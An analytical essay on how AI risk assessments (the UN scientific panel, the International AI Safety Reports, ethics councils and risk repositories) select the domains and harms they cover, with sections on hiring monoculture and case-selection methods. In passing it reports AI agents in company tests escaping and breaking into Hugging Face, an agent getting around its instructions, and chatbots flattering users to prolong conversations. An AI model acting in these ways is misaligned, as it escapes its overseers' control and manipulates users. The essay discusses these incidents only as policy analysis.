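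The panel partly agrees. It wrote in the press release that the immediate lesson was about people overlooking basic cybersecurity practices, but it considered the concern about training more serious. The two explanations are also compatible, since poor security explains how the agents could get out and training helps explain why they tried. OpenAI was responsible for both, so a finding of misalignment does not excuse the company.

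Tucker and colleagues have a better argument about remedies. The panel discusses making companies pay for damage but notes difficulties such as proving causation and deciding what counts as reasonable care. Tucker and colleagues reply that existing liability for corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, whether or not anyone accepts the disputed predictions of catastrophe. If the panel had started with an ordinary data breach, it might have given liability much more prominence.

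The framing could affect official inquiries into the incident. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour, and neglect how managers designed its environment, risk helping the company defend itself. Still, investigators have to establish what the agents did before deciding who should have prevented it, and the METR and Redwood investigation helps with that.

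### A definition without developers

The panel had faced a similar criticism in July, when Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected to the definition of AI in its preliminary report. The panel describes AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and that learn from experience in the form of data. The definition omits people, both as designers and as the source of a system's objectives.

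Salvaggio compares the UN panel's definition with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote that AI systems pursue "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy. Its 2023 revision removed both phrases. The EU AI Act restored the second in 2024, and the UN panel left it out again, along with any mention of objectives. So references to the developers' role have not declined steadily, and the OECD had removed "human-defined objectives" before the panel existed. But of the four definitions, the panel's gives the least information about where a system's behaviour comes from.

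Salvaggio connects this with Bengio's warnings about human extinction. Salvaggio thinks such warnings, like the industry's advertising, rest on the belief that the system itself deserves all the attention, which crowds out questions about the people who build it. The report's order of risks counts somewhat against this reading, since it lists abuse, mental health and disinformation before loss of control. A warning can also be true even if it is convenient for companies.

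Elsewhere in the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does discuss developers, with a section on the few firms that build the most capable models. It reports that 91 per cent of notable models in 2025 came from the private sector, and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable". Salvaggio acknowledges a passage that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions, but argues that much of the report undermines it.

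At least one passage supports Salvaggio. The panel wrote that chatbots "have developed" the habit of flattering users to prolong conversations. That sentence omits that companies trained those chatbots and decided what to reward. The omission matters because the panel treats this sycophancy as one of the most serious present harms, and a regulator needs to know whose decisions to change.

The panel comes closest to answering Salvaggio in a disclaimer in its September brief, which Tucker and colleagues quote, though it did not present the disclaimer as a reply. The panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". This concedes Salvaggio's main point about responsibility. Tucker and colleagues complain that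 the panel then forgets the disclaimer, for instance when it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group.

The definition may also affect which cases look important. Assessors who think of AI as a system that acts will tend to look for cases in which a system acted, and the break-in at Hugging Face is an excellent example. Those who see AI as a product would more readily choose a case in which a company ignored complaints. But the definition can't have been the only influence, because an incident with so many official inquiries would have attracted almost any panel.

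### Do the two reports divide the work?

The best defence of the Safety Report's narrower scope is that another body now covers the rest. Specialised reports can go deeper than general ones, and two panels covering everything would waste their experts' time. The table shows how the UN panel's preliminary report handles the six subjects missing from the Safety Report.

| Subject without a chapter in 2026 | Treatment by the UN panel in July 2026 |
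|---|---|
| Bias | Several passages, mainly on women, children, racial minorities and neglected languages |
| Global research divide | A major theme, with sections on unequal inputs and on the capacity to influence AI development |
| Market concentration | A section with figures on chips, computing power and models |
| Environment | A key point, an entry among the evidence gaps, and a planned brief |
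| Privacy | Passages on surveillance and on the data that companion chatbots collect |
| Copyright | Two passing mentions |

The panel therefore now covers five of the six subjects. It treats global inequality more prominently than the Safety Report did in 2025, probably because of its mandate and its membership from all regions. But coverage of the environment shrank from an 11-page chapter to a few short passages.

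Neither report fully addresses copyright. The UN panel mentions that legal clarity about copyrighted training data attracts investors, and it asks how copyright law might adapt to AI, but it does not examine what authors and artists lose.

The timing also weakens the defence. The Safety Report referred to the UN panel in February 2026, the same month the General Assembly appointed the panel's members. They had not yet met, so the Safety Report could only predict which subjects the panel would take up and how thoroughly, though Bengio may have had a good idea of the plans.

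The arrangement is also one-sided. Bengio and colleagues leave broader concerns to others, but the UN panel covers frontier risks too, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception by AI models and loss of control. Its first brief was about loss of control, the subject of the longest risk chapter in the 2026 Safety Report, and its brief on the environment is still to come. This fit the panel's plan to respond to developments as they arose, but under a strict division of labour, the Hugging Face incident would have fallen to the Safety Report.

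Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it seems. Besides Bengio, at least four of the 40 UN panel members had contributed to a Safety Report: Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf. The UN panel also cites the Safety Report, including for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that policymakers must act before the evidence is complete. This dilemma is a central message of both reports, but the two groups did not necessarily identify it independently.

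The 2026 Safety Report explains its narrower scope in the foreword and on a page about the report. The list of examples, however, is in the footnote, two pages before the executive summary. The summary states the report's focus on emerging risks, but it also states that the risks of general-purpose AI "fall into three categories", without limiting this to emerging risks. A minister who reads only the summary could mistake the remaining eight subjects for the whole field.

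Readers of the UN report get less help. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that its coverage is incomplete, but it does not describe a division of labour with the Safety Report, which it lists in its references like any other source. It describes other expert assessments in general as valuable but limited by geography, sector or a lack of continuity. On its website, the panel calls its *Preliminary Report* a "first-of-its-kind" scientific assessment, which gives readers no reason to look for a companion volume. Readers who want to know about copyright have to go back to the Safety Report of January 2025.

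## Domains and harms that most assessments leave out

The German Ethics Council had no chapter on employment, and the UN panel hardly mentioned copyright. Almost any report has gaps like these. A gap matters more if most assessments share it, because readers then can't easily fill it by reading a different report. Finding these shared gaps requires counting how many assessments cover each topic.

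### Ten assessments and twelve domains

The table compares ten assessments: the German Ethics Council's opinion, the 2020 reports by FRA and CDEI, Annex III of the EU AI Act, three company documents (OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and Google DeepMind's framework), both editions of the International AI Safety Report, and the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The company documents share a column because their risk categories are so similar.

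"Yes" means that the domain, or a use within it, appears in the document's own list of chapters, fields, sectors, areas or main risks. "Part" means that the document covers it under a heading about something else. A dash means neither, though the document may still mention the domain in passing. "Excluded" means that the law or mandate rules the domain out.

| Domain | Ethics Council | FRA | CDEI | Annex III | Three companies | Safety Report 2025 | Safety Report 2026 | UN panel |
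|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Education | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes |
| Policing and courts | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Public benefits | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Employment | – | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Finance | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Media and elections | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
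| Infrastructure | Part | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Chatbots as companions or therapists | Part | – | – | – | – | – | Part | Part |
| AI companies' internal use | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Military | – | – | – | Excluded | – | – | – | Excluded |
| Data work | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Some cells are judgement calls. FRA gets a "Part" for media because it studied targeted advertising, and the companies get one because Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation. Annex III gets a "Yes" for health because its list includes emergency triage, although most medical AI falls under other parts of the Act. Data work here means labelling, rating and filtering the material AI models learn from.

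Media and elections is the only row with an entry in every column. Health has five entries, and the remaining rows have four or fewer. Nobody had a heading for the military or data work, and only the companies had one for their own internal use of AI.

A dash is more informative for CDEI than for the companies. The companies sort risks by what a model can do, so their column would be nearly empty even if they had thought hard about schools and hospitals. CDEI set out to choose sectors and could have chosen education.

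The ten documents are themselves a rather European selection. A central bank's report on AI would add a "Yes" for finance, and a defence ministry's would add one for the military, where the table now shows dashes. Larger samples are therefore a useful check, although the researchers who compiled them mostly counted topics and harms, which only partly correspond to domains.

### Counts across many documents

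*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects general lists of AI risks and sorts the entries by kind of harm. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents, sorted into 24 kinds of risk, such as fraud, environmental harm and excessive reliance on AI. On average, a document covered eight of the 24, with a range from one to 20.

Failures of AI systems themselves and socioeconomic and environmental harm each appeared in more than three-quarters of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed. Only 7 per cent covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 per cent covered the welfare of AI systems, which matters if some of them can suffer. The repository can't show whether these are serious omissions, because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk was. They also left out lists of risks in a single domain,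 such as medical diagnosis, so a subject that looks neglected may have a literature of its own.

An earlier count appears to show much better coverage. In *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) looked for 25 ethical topics in 112 documents from 25 countries, published between 2016 and mid-2019. The average document touched on 15.2 of the topics, or 61 per cent, compared with a third in the MIT repository.

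The difference depends largely on whether a brief mention counts as covering a topic. Schiff and colleagues gave a topic 1 point for a brief mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. The mean score was 0.96 per topic, or 24 points for the average document. For 15.2 topics to earn 24 points, about 8.8 must have earned 2 points and 6.4 must have earned 1. The average document therefore mentioned about 15 topics but discussed only about nine in substance, or 35 per cent of the list. The two teams used different schemes and documents, so the closeness of 35 per cent to a third may be a coincidence.

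Companies covered 12 topics on average, governments and international bodies 16.6, and non-governmental organisations 15.5. Company documents were also much shorter, at 14 pages compared with 39 and 46, which may explain part of the gap. Companies concentrated on problems that seem to have a technical fix, such as bias and transparency, while public bodies paid more attention to unemployment and economic growth.

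Six topics got the least attention:

- cultural sensitivity
- artificial general intelligence and threats to human existence
- psychological effects
- misinformation
- relations between people
- relations between people and robots

Two of these have since become prominent. Every column of the table now has an entry for media and elections, and companies test their models for some of the dangers that writers in 2019 mostly considered remote or unrealistic. An omission can therefore disappear within a few years once the technology or the news changes. Psychological effects and relationships with machines have gained attention more slowly and have no heading of their own in the table.

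Research papers have gaps too. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) read 526 papers published at the two leading AI ethics conferences from 2018 to 2021. They classed 52 per cent as concrete, meaning that the papers dealt with an existing application or particular groups of people. The rest discussed ideas such as fairness in the abstract. They found no mention of AI affecting some people worse than others in 40 per cent of the papers, though this share fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 29 per cent in 2021. Papers that identified the people affected mostly did so by race or gender.

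Birhane and colleagues also noticed a limit of their own method. A paper about China's social credit system, which rewards and punishes people for their conduct, clearly belonged to AI ethics but did not fit their categories. They had built those categories around papers that follow a fairness template, as most papers at the two conferences do. A count that relies on categories drawn from typical papers can miss unusual work for the same reason that the assessments do.

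Two reviews sorted studies by area of use, and health was the most common named area in both. Batool, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *Responsible AI Governance*, examined 61 studies of AI governance. Ten were about healthcare and three about robotics, while 25 named no area. Huang, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Concerns of Generative AI and Mitigation Strategies*, examined 39 studies of generative AI.

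| Area (Huang and colleagues) | Studies |
|---|---|
| AI in general | 11 |
| Healthcare | 10 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 |
| Public safety | 4 |
| Education | 3 |
| Law | 3 |
| Effects on society | 3 |

Huang and colleagues let a study count towards more than one area, but they have no category for the military or companionship. They describe economics, including job losses, as an area but list no study under it. Medicine has had ethics committees and ethics journals for decades, which probably explains its lead in the number of studies better than any special danger of medical AI. An assessor who chooses domains by the amount of available research will therefore tend to choose health again.

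### Laws and incidents as a check

Lawmakers and researchers overlook different domains. *The MIT AI Governance Map*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, covers about 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents in a snapshot from 23 March 2026, which a language model classified by economic sector. It found that public administration, scientific research, information and national security came up most often, while hotels, restaurants, office support services and property rental came up least.

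Most of these documents come from the United States, chiefly from the federal government, which is responsible for defence and for its own agencies. The language model also tended to overestimate coverage where there was little. An earlier pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, compared five models with six human reviewers, but on only six documents. Still, the map is good evidence that some institutions address national security. American officials write about it a great deal, although ethics councils and scientific panels leave it out.

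Economic harm, by contrast, is common in the lists that Slattery and colleagues collected. But Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws and other governance instruments on 29 risks and found economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. The average score was 0.64 on a scale from 0, where an instrument does not address a risk, to 3, where it contains both measures and a way to enforce them. These are one person's scores, but they suggest that a risk can appear in most lists and still have hardly any rules that address it.

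Incident databases, which record cases where AI has caused harm, can help show which domains an assessment has left out. The European Commission used one in its first review of Annex III and found that only about a tenth of the incidents were likely to fall within the eight listed areas. These databases also miss some harms, because an incident is recorded only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and makes it public, usually through a journalist.

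Rejected job applicants, for instance, can rarely connect the harm with AI. Kyle Behm is an exception. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells his case, which the writer Cathy O'Neil made known. After repeated rejections, Behm eventually found out that all the firms were using the same hiring test, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. Armies and companies that use AI out of public view also have reasons to keep failures secret. Databases are therefore good evidence that a neglected harm exists, but weak evidence that a harm missing from them is rare.

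### Which gaps have a good excuse

An assessor can defend an omission by pointing to the mandate, to a lack of evidence, or to a specialist body that already covers the subject. The last defence works well for finance, which has only two entries in the table, because banks and insurers have their own supervisors and a general report can leave the details to them. It works less well if the report draws conclusions about AI as a whole.

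The usual defence for leaving out military AI is that it falls outside the assessment's mandate, but the two exclusions in the table have different origins. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so European lawmakers had a legal reason to avoid at least part of the subject.

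A July 2025 draft of the resolution that founded the UN panel, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, limits the panel's activities to "the non-military domain". The UN General Assembly had passed a separate resolution on military AI, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, which does not cover civilian AI. Member states evidently could discuss military AI at the UN but preferred to do so separately from the panel's work.

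The limit is also easy to overlook because it is in the preamble of the draft, while the clause on the panel's task in the UN General Assembly's adopted text mentions only the "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence". Someone who reads only that clause would expect a chapter on weapons.

This division of labour is sensible for weapons that only armies use, but awkward for general-purpose models, which can have civilian and military customers at the same time. The UN panel can describe how an AI agent got around its instructions in a company's test, but it can't consider what the same tendency would mean in a military command system. The military resolution covers that system but not the civilian test. Each document's omission is defensible on its own, but neither document covers the connection between the test and the military system.

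**Chatbots as companions or therapists.** A lack of evidence no longer justifies leaving these uses out of a general assessment. It did in 2019, when Schiff and colleagues finished collecting their documents, and to some extent in early 2023, when the German Ethics Council discussed therapy apps but not companions. But by July 2026, the UN panel could report how many American adults turn to chatbots for therapy and how often the answers were harmful.

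The way assessors usually look for problems may also explain the omission. They ask what a hospital, a school or an authority does with AI, and they interview its staff. But users choose companion chatbots on their own and talk to them at home, so no member of staff can describe what happens. FRA's interviewers could have visited every public body in Finland without hearing about these chatbots. I expect the same omission in any assessment that relies on interviews with institutions, whatever its mandate.

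**AI companies' internal use.** Only the companies' own documents have an entry in this row. Of the risks in the MIT repository that researchers could classify by cause and timing, 13 per cent arise before an AI system is deployed, 62 per cent arise afterwards, and the rest span both stages or have no clear timing. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to deployed systems "may blind us to threats from development itself". The repository's figures are an imperfect guide to internal use, though, because staff may use a model for months before any customer does, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as deployment.

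The defence that specialists already cover the subject is weaker here than anywhere else in the table, because the specialists are the companies an assessor would need to examine. Lack of evidence is a better excuse, since outsiders mostly see what a company chooses to show them. That excuse has become less convincing since the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a company's own tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had no heading for such risks in its July report but made the break-in the subject of its September brief, so this gap may already be closing.

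The agents had communicated with one another, so the incident also makes risks from interacting AI systems, one of the rarest entries in the repository, look more important.

**Data work.** Most assessments begin with the finished system, so they tend to leave out the people who label images or rate a chatbot's answers during its development. None of the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT scheme is specifically about these workers. The nearest is a broad one on inequality and worse jobs. Salvaggio similarly complained that the UN panel's definition leaves out the people who develop and train AI, although he was mainly concerned with who is responsible for harm.

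None of the mandates excludes data work, and several seem to invite it. The German Ethics Council came close to covering it when it described the conditions of people who check posts for social media platforms. The panel's brief includes the impacts of AI, some of which surely fall on the people who prepare training data. The omission seems to result from where assessors start looking, and it is the least justified gap in the table.

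The documents don't quite leave out poorer countries. The 2025 Safety Report had a chapter on the global research divide, and the UN panel made inequality between countries a major theme. But the evidence is narrower than the coverage, so even a whole chapter on the global South may have to rely on findings from the North. Schiff and colleagues read only documents available in English, and the MIT map is mostly American.

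### Ten employers and one model

No choice of chapters would be enough to reveal a harm that spans domains. Hiring is the best-studied example of how such a harm can arise, although most of the research compares employers rather than whole domains.

Suppose that ten employers each reject 20 per cent of applicants, and that everyone applies to all ten. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, or about one in ten million. If they all use the same model with the same cut-off, all ten reject the same 20 per cent of applicants. Each employer rejects 20 per cent in both cases, so an auditor who visited them one by one would find no difference.

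Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models firms that can use either a shared algorithm or their own, less accurate judgement. It shows that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can make the firms themselves worse off. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Creel and Hellman argued that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair even if the decisions are accurate overall.

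In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring the effect by dividing the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share expected if the decisions were independent. A result of 1 means the overlap is no greater than chance. For the ten employers with one model, the result is 0.2 divided by 0.0000001024, or almost two million. In tests on three standard fairness datasets, models with shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results for models adapted from one general-purpose model were mixed and depended on how the researchers had adapted it.

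Real employers are less extreme. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as risk tolerance, trust and planning ability. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of people already doing it. The company usually reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Its models recommended rejecting 41.8 per cent of applications on average.

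Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent got ten negative recommendations. If every application had an independent 41.8 per cent chance of failing, only about one person in 6,000 would get ten negative recommendations. This comparison is rough because some jobs are harder to get than others. The researchers' baseline accounts for that, and the observed rate was still significantly higher than the baseline for every number of applications they examined.

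People who apply for ten jobs are an unusual group, however. Those who succeed early tend to stop applying, so the group may contain many applicants whom any employer would have turned down. A simulation in the same study largely avoids this problem, because the vendor ran its models on a random sample of applicants, including models for jobs they had never applied for. The shared vendor made repeated rejection more likely, since applicants would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. But no one was rejected for every job, and even the least successful person in the sample was recommended by 52 of the 495 models.

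The researchers also looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. In that experiment, the rate of rejection by every firm was about what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the kinds of jobs, so the comparison doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused the difference. But it counts against the idea that employers always agree on whom to reject.

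Hedden and Raghavan think the worry about exclusion is largely mistaken. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one, however many algorithms employers use. A firm that can't get its first choice hires the next person on its list, so someone turned down by one firm may well be hired by another.

They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms that hire one after the other. With a shared algorithm, there are six possible rankings of the candidates, and each candidate comes last, and so is not hired, in two of them. With two separate algorithms, there are 36 possible pairs of rankings, and each candidate goes unhired in 12. The risk is one in three either way. A shared algorithm may even make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to check.

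This is a good reply to the example of the ten employers, which depends on jobs being unlimited. It works less well for decisions with no fixed number of places. A bank that approves one more loan needn't refuse another, and a benefits office doesn't have a fixed number of eligible claimants. If such decision-makers use a cut-off score and separate algorithms, more people would be approved by at least one of them, as Hedden and Raghavan's own argument implies. Some of those extra approvals would be mistakes, but the same person would no longer face the same shared error at every office.

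The question of whether the same people are rejected repeatedly is most pressing across domains, where there is the least evidence. *Algorithmic Pluralism* describes monocultures as increasingly common in employment, healthcare, lending and criminal justice, but the data on real rejections come only from hiring. Nobody has yet tracked the same people's applications to employers, banks and landlords.

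Combining figures can also hide a harm. Across all the jobs in the pymetrics data, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, and American officials start to suspect discrimination when it falls below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, about 11 per cent of the jobs with enough data fell significantly below that level for Black applicants. Those jobs received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An assessor therefore has to examine the same decisions separately and together, and in this case only the vendor had the records to do both.

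## Criteria for choosing case domains

Political scientists who study three or four countries out of nearly 200 face the same choice as assessors of AI, and they have worked out which conclusions different kinds of case can support. Seawright and Gerring describe seven kinds in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (2008). They accept that researchers often choose cases based on time, money, expertise and access, but these factors don't make one case better evidence than another. Researchers who choose this way should at least work out afterwards how their cases compare with the rest.

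Choosing case domains at random would be unbiased, but four or five domains chosen this way could easily be unrepresentative. Seawright and Gerring had a computer draw 500 random samples from a population with an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 cases in each sample, the sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.009. With five cases, it was 0.128, which means that about a third of the samples missed the true average by more than that.

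### Seven kinds of case

The definitions in the table follow Seawright and Gerring, but the AI examples do not come from them.

| Kind of case | What it can support | What it can't support | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical: fits a known pattern | How the pattern comes about | That the pattern holds elsewhere | An ordinary hospital where doctors trust scan-reading software too much |
| Diverse: two or more cases that cover the full range | Claims meant to hold across the range | How common each value is | Social media, with heavy use of AI, and schools, with little |
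| Extreme: very high or low on one measure | New ideas about causes and effects | How often something happens | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| Deviant: contradicts the usual pattern | New explanations, or the refutation of a rule without exceptions | Claims about other cases, until someone tests the new explanation | A benefits office where officials often overrule the software |
| Influential: changes the overall result if left out | Whether a finding depends on one case | Claims about the average case | Public administration in the invented scores for six domains |
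| Most similar: two cases alike except for the suspected cause | That the cause makes a difference | That no hidden difference is responsible | Two benefits offices with the same software, only one of which makes officials justify following it |
| Most different: two cases that share only the suspected cause and the outcome | That other factors are not necessary | What happens without the cause | A hospital and an air force that both automate a task and both lose skills |

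Diverse cases are probably the best choice for a general assessment. Seawright and Gerring think they have a stronger claim to represent a population than any other small sample. However, studying one dangerous domain and one harmless one doesn't show that half of all domains are dangerous. Typical cases are harder to identify, because a case is typical only relative to a pattern that may be wrong. Simulations by Hertog also show that a pattern across many cases is not a reliable guide to causes in any single case.

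This advice was written for researchers who test causal claims and know the whole population of cases. AI assessments often only rank harms, and nobody has a complete list of the uses of AI. Gisselquist (2014) points out in *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* that political scientists often lack such a list too, for instance when they study protests. Many admit that they chose their cases for practical reasons and constructed the comparison later.

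Gisselquist also defends selecting cases on the outcome when testing whether a condition is necessary. Suppose someone claims that software wrongly stops people's benefits only where no official reviews the result. The right cases to examine are those in which software wrongly stopped benefits, and a single one that an official had reviewed would refute the claim. Geddes's warning about missing cases does not apply here, because the claim is not about how common such errors are.

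### A simulation of eleven selection rules

Plümper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019), in *Case selection and causal inferences in qualitative comparative research*, compared eleven rules for choosing two cases. They used simulated data, so they knew the true answer. In the standard version, each case had an outcome *y* that depended on a suspected cause *x*, another influence *z*, and chance *e*:

*y* = *x* + *z* + *e*

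The true effect of *x* was therefore 1. The researchers used each rule to pick two cases, then estimated the effect by dividing the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*. They repeated this with 1,000 random samples and calculated the typical error (the root mean squared error). The table shows six of the rules, applied to samples of 100 cases with *x* and *z* unrelated.

| Rule for choosing the two cases | Typical error |
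|---|---|
| As different as possible in *x*, as similar as possible in *z* | 0.36 |
| As different as possible in *x* | 0.41 |
| As different as possible in *x* and *y*, as similar as possible in *z* | 1.56 |
| As similar as possible in *z* | 6.93 |
| As different as possible in *y* | 12.79 |
| Random | 17.35 |

The gap is so large because the estimate divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in *x*. Suppose *z* and chance together add 2 to the difference in outcomes. If the two cases differ by 5 in *x*, the estimate is off by 2/5, or 0.4. If they differ by only 0.1, it is off by 20. A random pair sometimes has almost the same *x*, and a few such pairs greatly increase the average error. The errors for the bad rules also vary widely for this reason. Random selection, for example, had an error of 6.0 with 60 cases to choose from and 17.3 with 100.

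Looking at the outcome raised even the best rule's error from 0.36 to 1.56. That rule's error also roughly doubled when *x* and *z* were very closely related, and again when the outcome was a yes or no. An assessor who records only whether a harm occurred, and not how severe it was, therefore loses useful information.

Plümper and colleagues studied only pairs of cases and only causal claims, and they don't extend their results to exploratory research. The number of cases also matters. Herron and Quinn (2016), in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, evaluated nine methods and found that simple random sampling beat most of the others, even with only five or seven cases. Plümper and colleagues consider this compatible with their own result for two cases.

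An assessor who wants to show that unequal power makes the harms of AI worse should compare domains that differ in how unequally power is distributed but are otherwise alike, rather than start from the worst scandals. This rule doesn't help an assessor who doesn't yet know which harms to look for. Known scandals are a sensible place to begin that search.

### When one case is enough

*Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) argues that a single case can support a general claim if the researcher chooses it well. In one of its examples, an occupational medicine clinic wanted to know whether organic solvents damage workers' brains. The clinic looked for a workplace that followed all the safety rules rather than taking a representative sample. If workers suffered damage there, workers at more careless firms probably did too. Flyvbjerg calls such a workplace a critical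 case, because what is true there is probably true in most or all other cases.

The logic also works in reverse. To test the idea that well-paid workers lose their working-class identity, sociologists studied Luton, a prosperous English town where the idea was most likely to be true. They found a separate working-class culture even there, so the idea was probably wrong for less prosperous towns too.

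A critical case for automation bias might be a hospital where experienced, well-trained radiologists have plenty of time for each scan. If these radiologists still overlooked the software's mistakes, busy officials with less training probably would too, so one such hospital could be better evidence than several ordinary ones.

Choosing a critical case requires knowing a lot about it in advance, and Flyvbjerg admits he chose wrongly. He studied the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there. If planners lost to powerful interests in Aalborg, he reasoned, they would lose anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through, he discovered that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also unusually powerful, so the city was not a critical case. The hospital might not be one either, if its software is so good that doctors have more reason to trust it than officials have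 to trust theirs.

Flyvbjerg's argument also applies to only some of the claims in AI assessments. The hospital case could show that automation bias persists under good working conditions, but not that it is a bigger problem than misuse, because ranking harms requires cases from several domains.

### Nine proposed criteria

The following criteria combine this research with the problems found in the assessments discussed so far. They are a proposal, not an established standard.

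1. List the full set of candidate domains before choosing any.
2. State the selection rule, including the practical reasons.
3. Vary the features that probably matter: how reversible the harm is, how many people it affects, how unequal the power is, and how much the AI does without a human check.
4. Include a domain where experts expect little harm.
5. Include one cross-domain harm, and the companies that develop the systems.
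6. Publish what was left out, and why.
7. Name the domains that support each general conclusion.
8. Repeat the analysis, leaving out one domain at a time.
9. Set a date for choosing again.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made list of domains. In this study, 272 AI experts from 37 countries rated how vulnerable 14 sectors are to 24 risks. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They gave lower ratings to hotels and restaurants, agriculture and manufacturing, and arts and entertainment, so these are candidates for the domain with little expected harm.

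These ratings are opinions, and 79 per cent of the experts came from Europe or North America. The results also depended on the question, since excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth when they estimated severity. A list of industries also represents home use poorly, so an assessor would have to add companion chatbots separately.

Some researchers state their selection rules. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) explains that the project started with financial services because the sector is economically central, technologically mature and used to managing risk. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), an interview study with 16 people, included only domains with earlier research on AI. Both rules are sensible for their projects, and stating them lets readers see their drawbacks. The first favours a sector that is good at managing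 risk, and the second favours domains that researchers already know.

The four features partly follow *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), which recommends prioritizing tasks that affect many people or especially vulnerable groups. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds that the choice of domain can determine which type of harm an assessor measures and in what units. Harm is naturally measured in deaths for weapons and in money for fraud. An assessor who chooses only one kind of domain may end up with a measure that doesn't work for the others.

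Naming the domains that support a finding takes little effort and would have prevented several of the overstatements in earlier sections. It is useful because the same model can cause different harms in different sectors, as *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what large companies disclose about AI risks, points out. If a report says that bias was the main problem in hospitals and benefits offices, a bank can compare those settings with its own.

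Leaving out one domain at a time is a simple version of Cook's distance, which statisticians use to measure how much a result changes without a given case. In the invented scores for six domains, bias had the highest average, ahead of misuse. Leaving out either medicine or administration puts misuse first. Leaving out education ties the two, and leaving out finance ties bias with loss of skills. Bias stays clearly ahead only if the assessor leaves out the military or the AI companies. The scores for those six domains therefore don't reliably put any harm first.

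### Choosing the Ethics Council's fields again

The German Ethics Council asked whether handing tasks to machines expands or diminishes human authorship. The table scores ten candidate domains for assessing that question, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The scores are rough, illustrative judgements, and another assessor would give different ones.

| Candidate domain | Hard to undo | People affected | Unequal power | AI acts unchecked |
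|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| School education | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Public communication | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Public administration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Employment | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Finance | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Military | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Companion chatbots | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| AI companies' internal use | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Farming | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

"Unequal power" here means the power of an institution or professional over the person affected. AI companies score low on this criterion because the victims of an escaped agent are usually strangers to the company.

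The four fields the Council chose cover the full range of only one feature, how much the AI does unchecked. This fits its stated aim of choosing fields that differ in how far AI may replace people. None of the fields scores low on any of the other three features.

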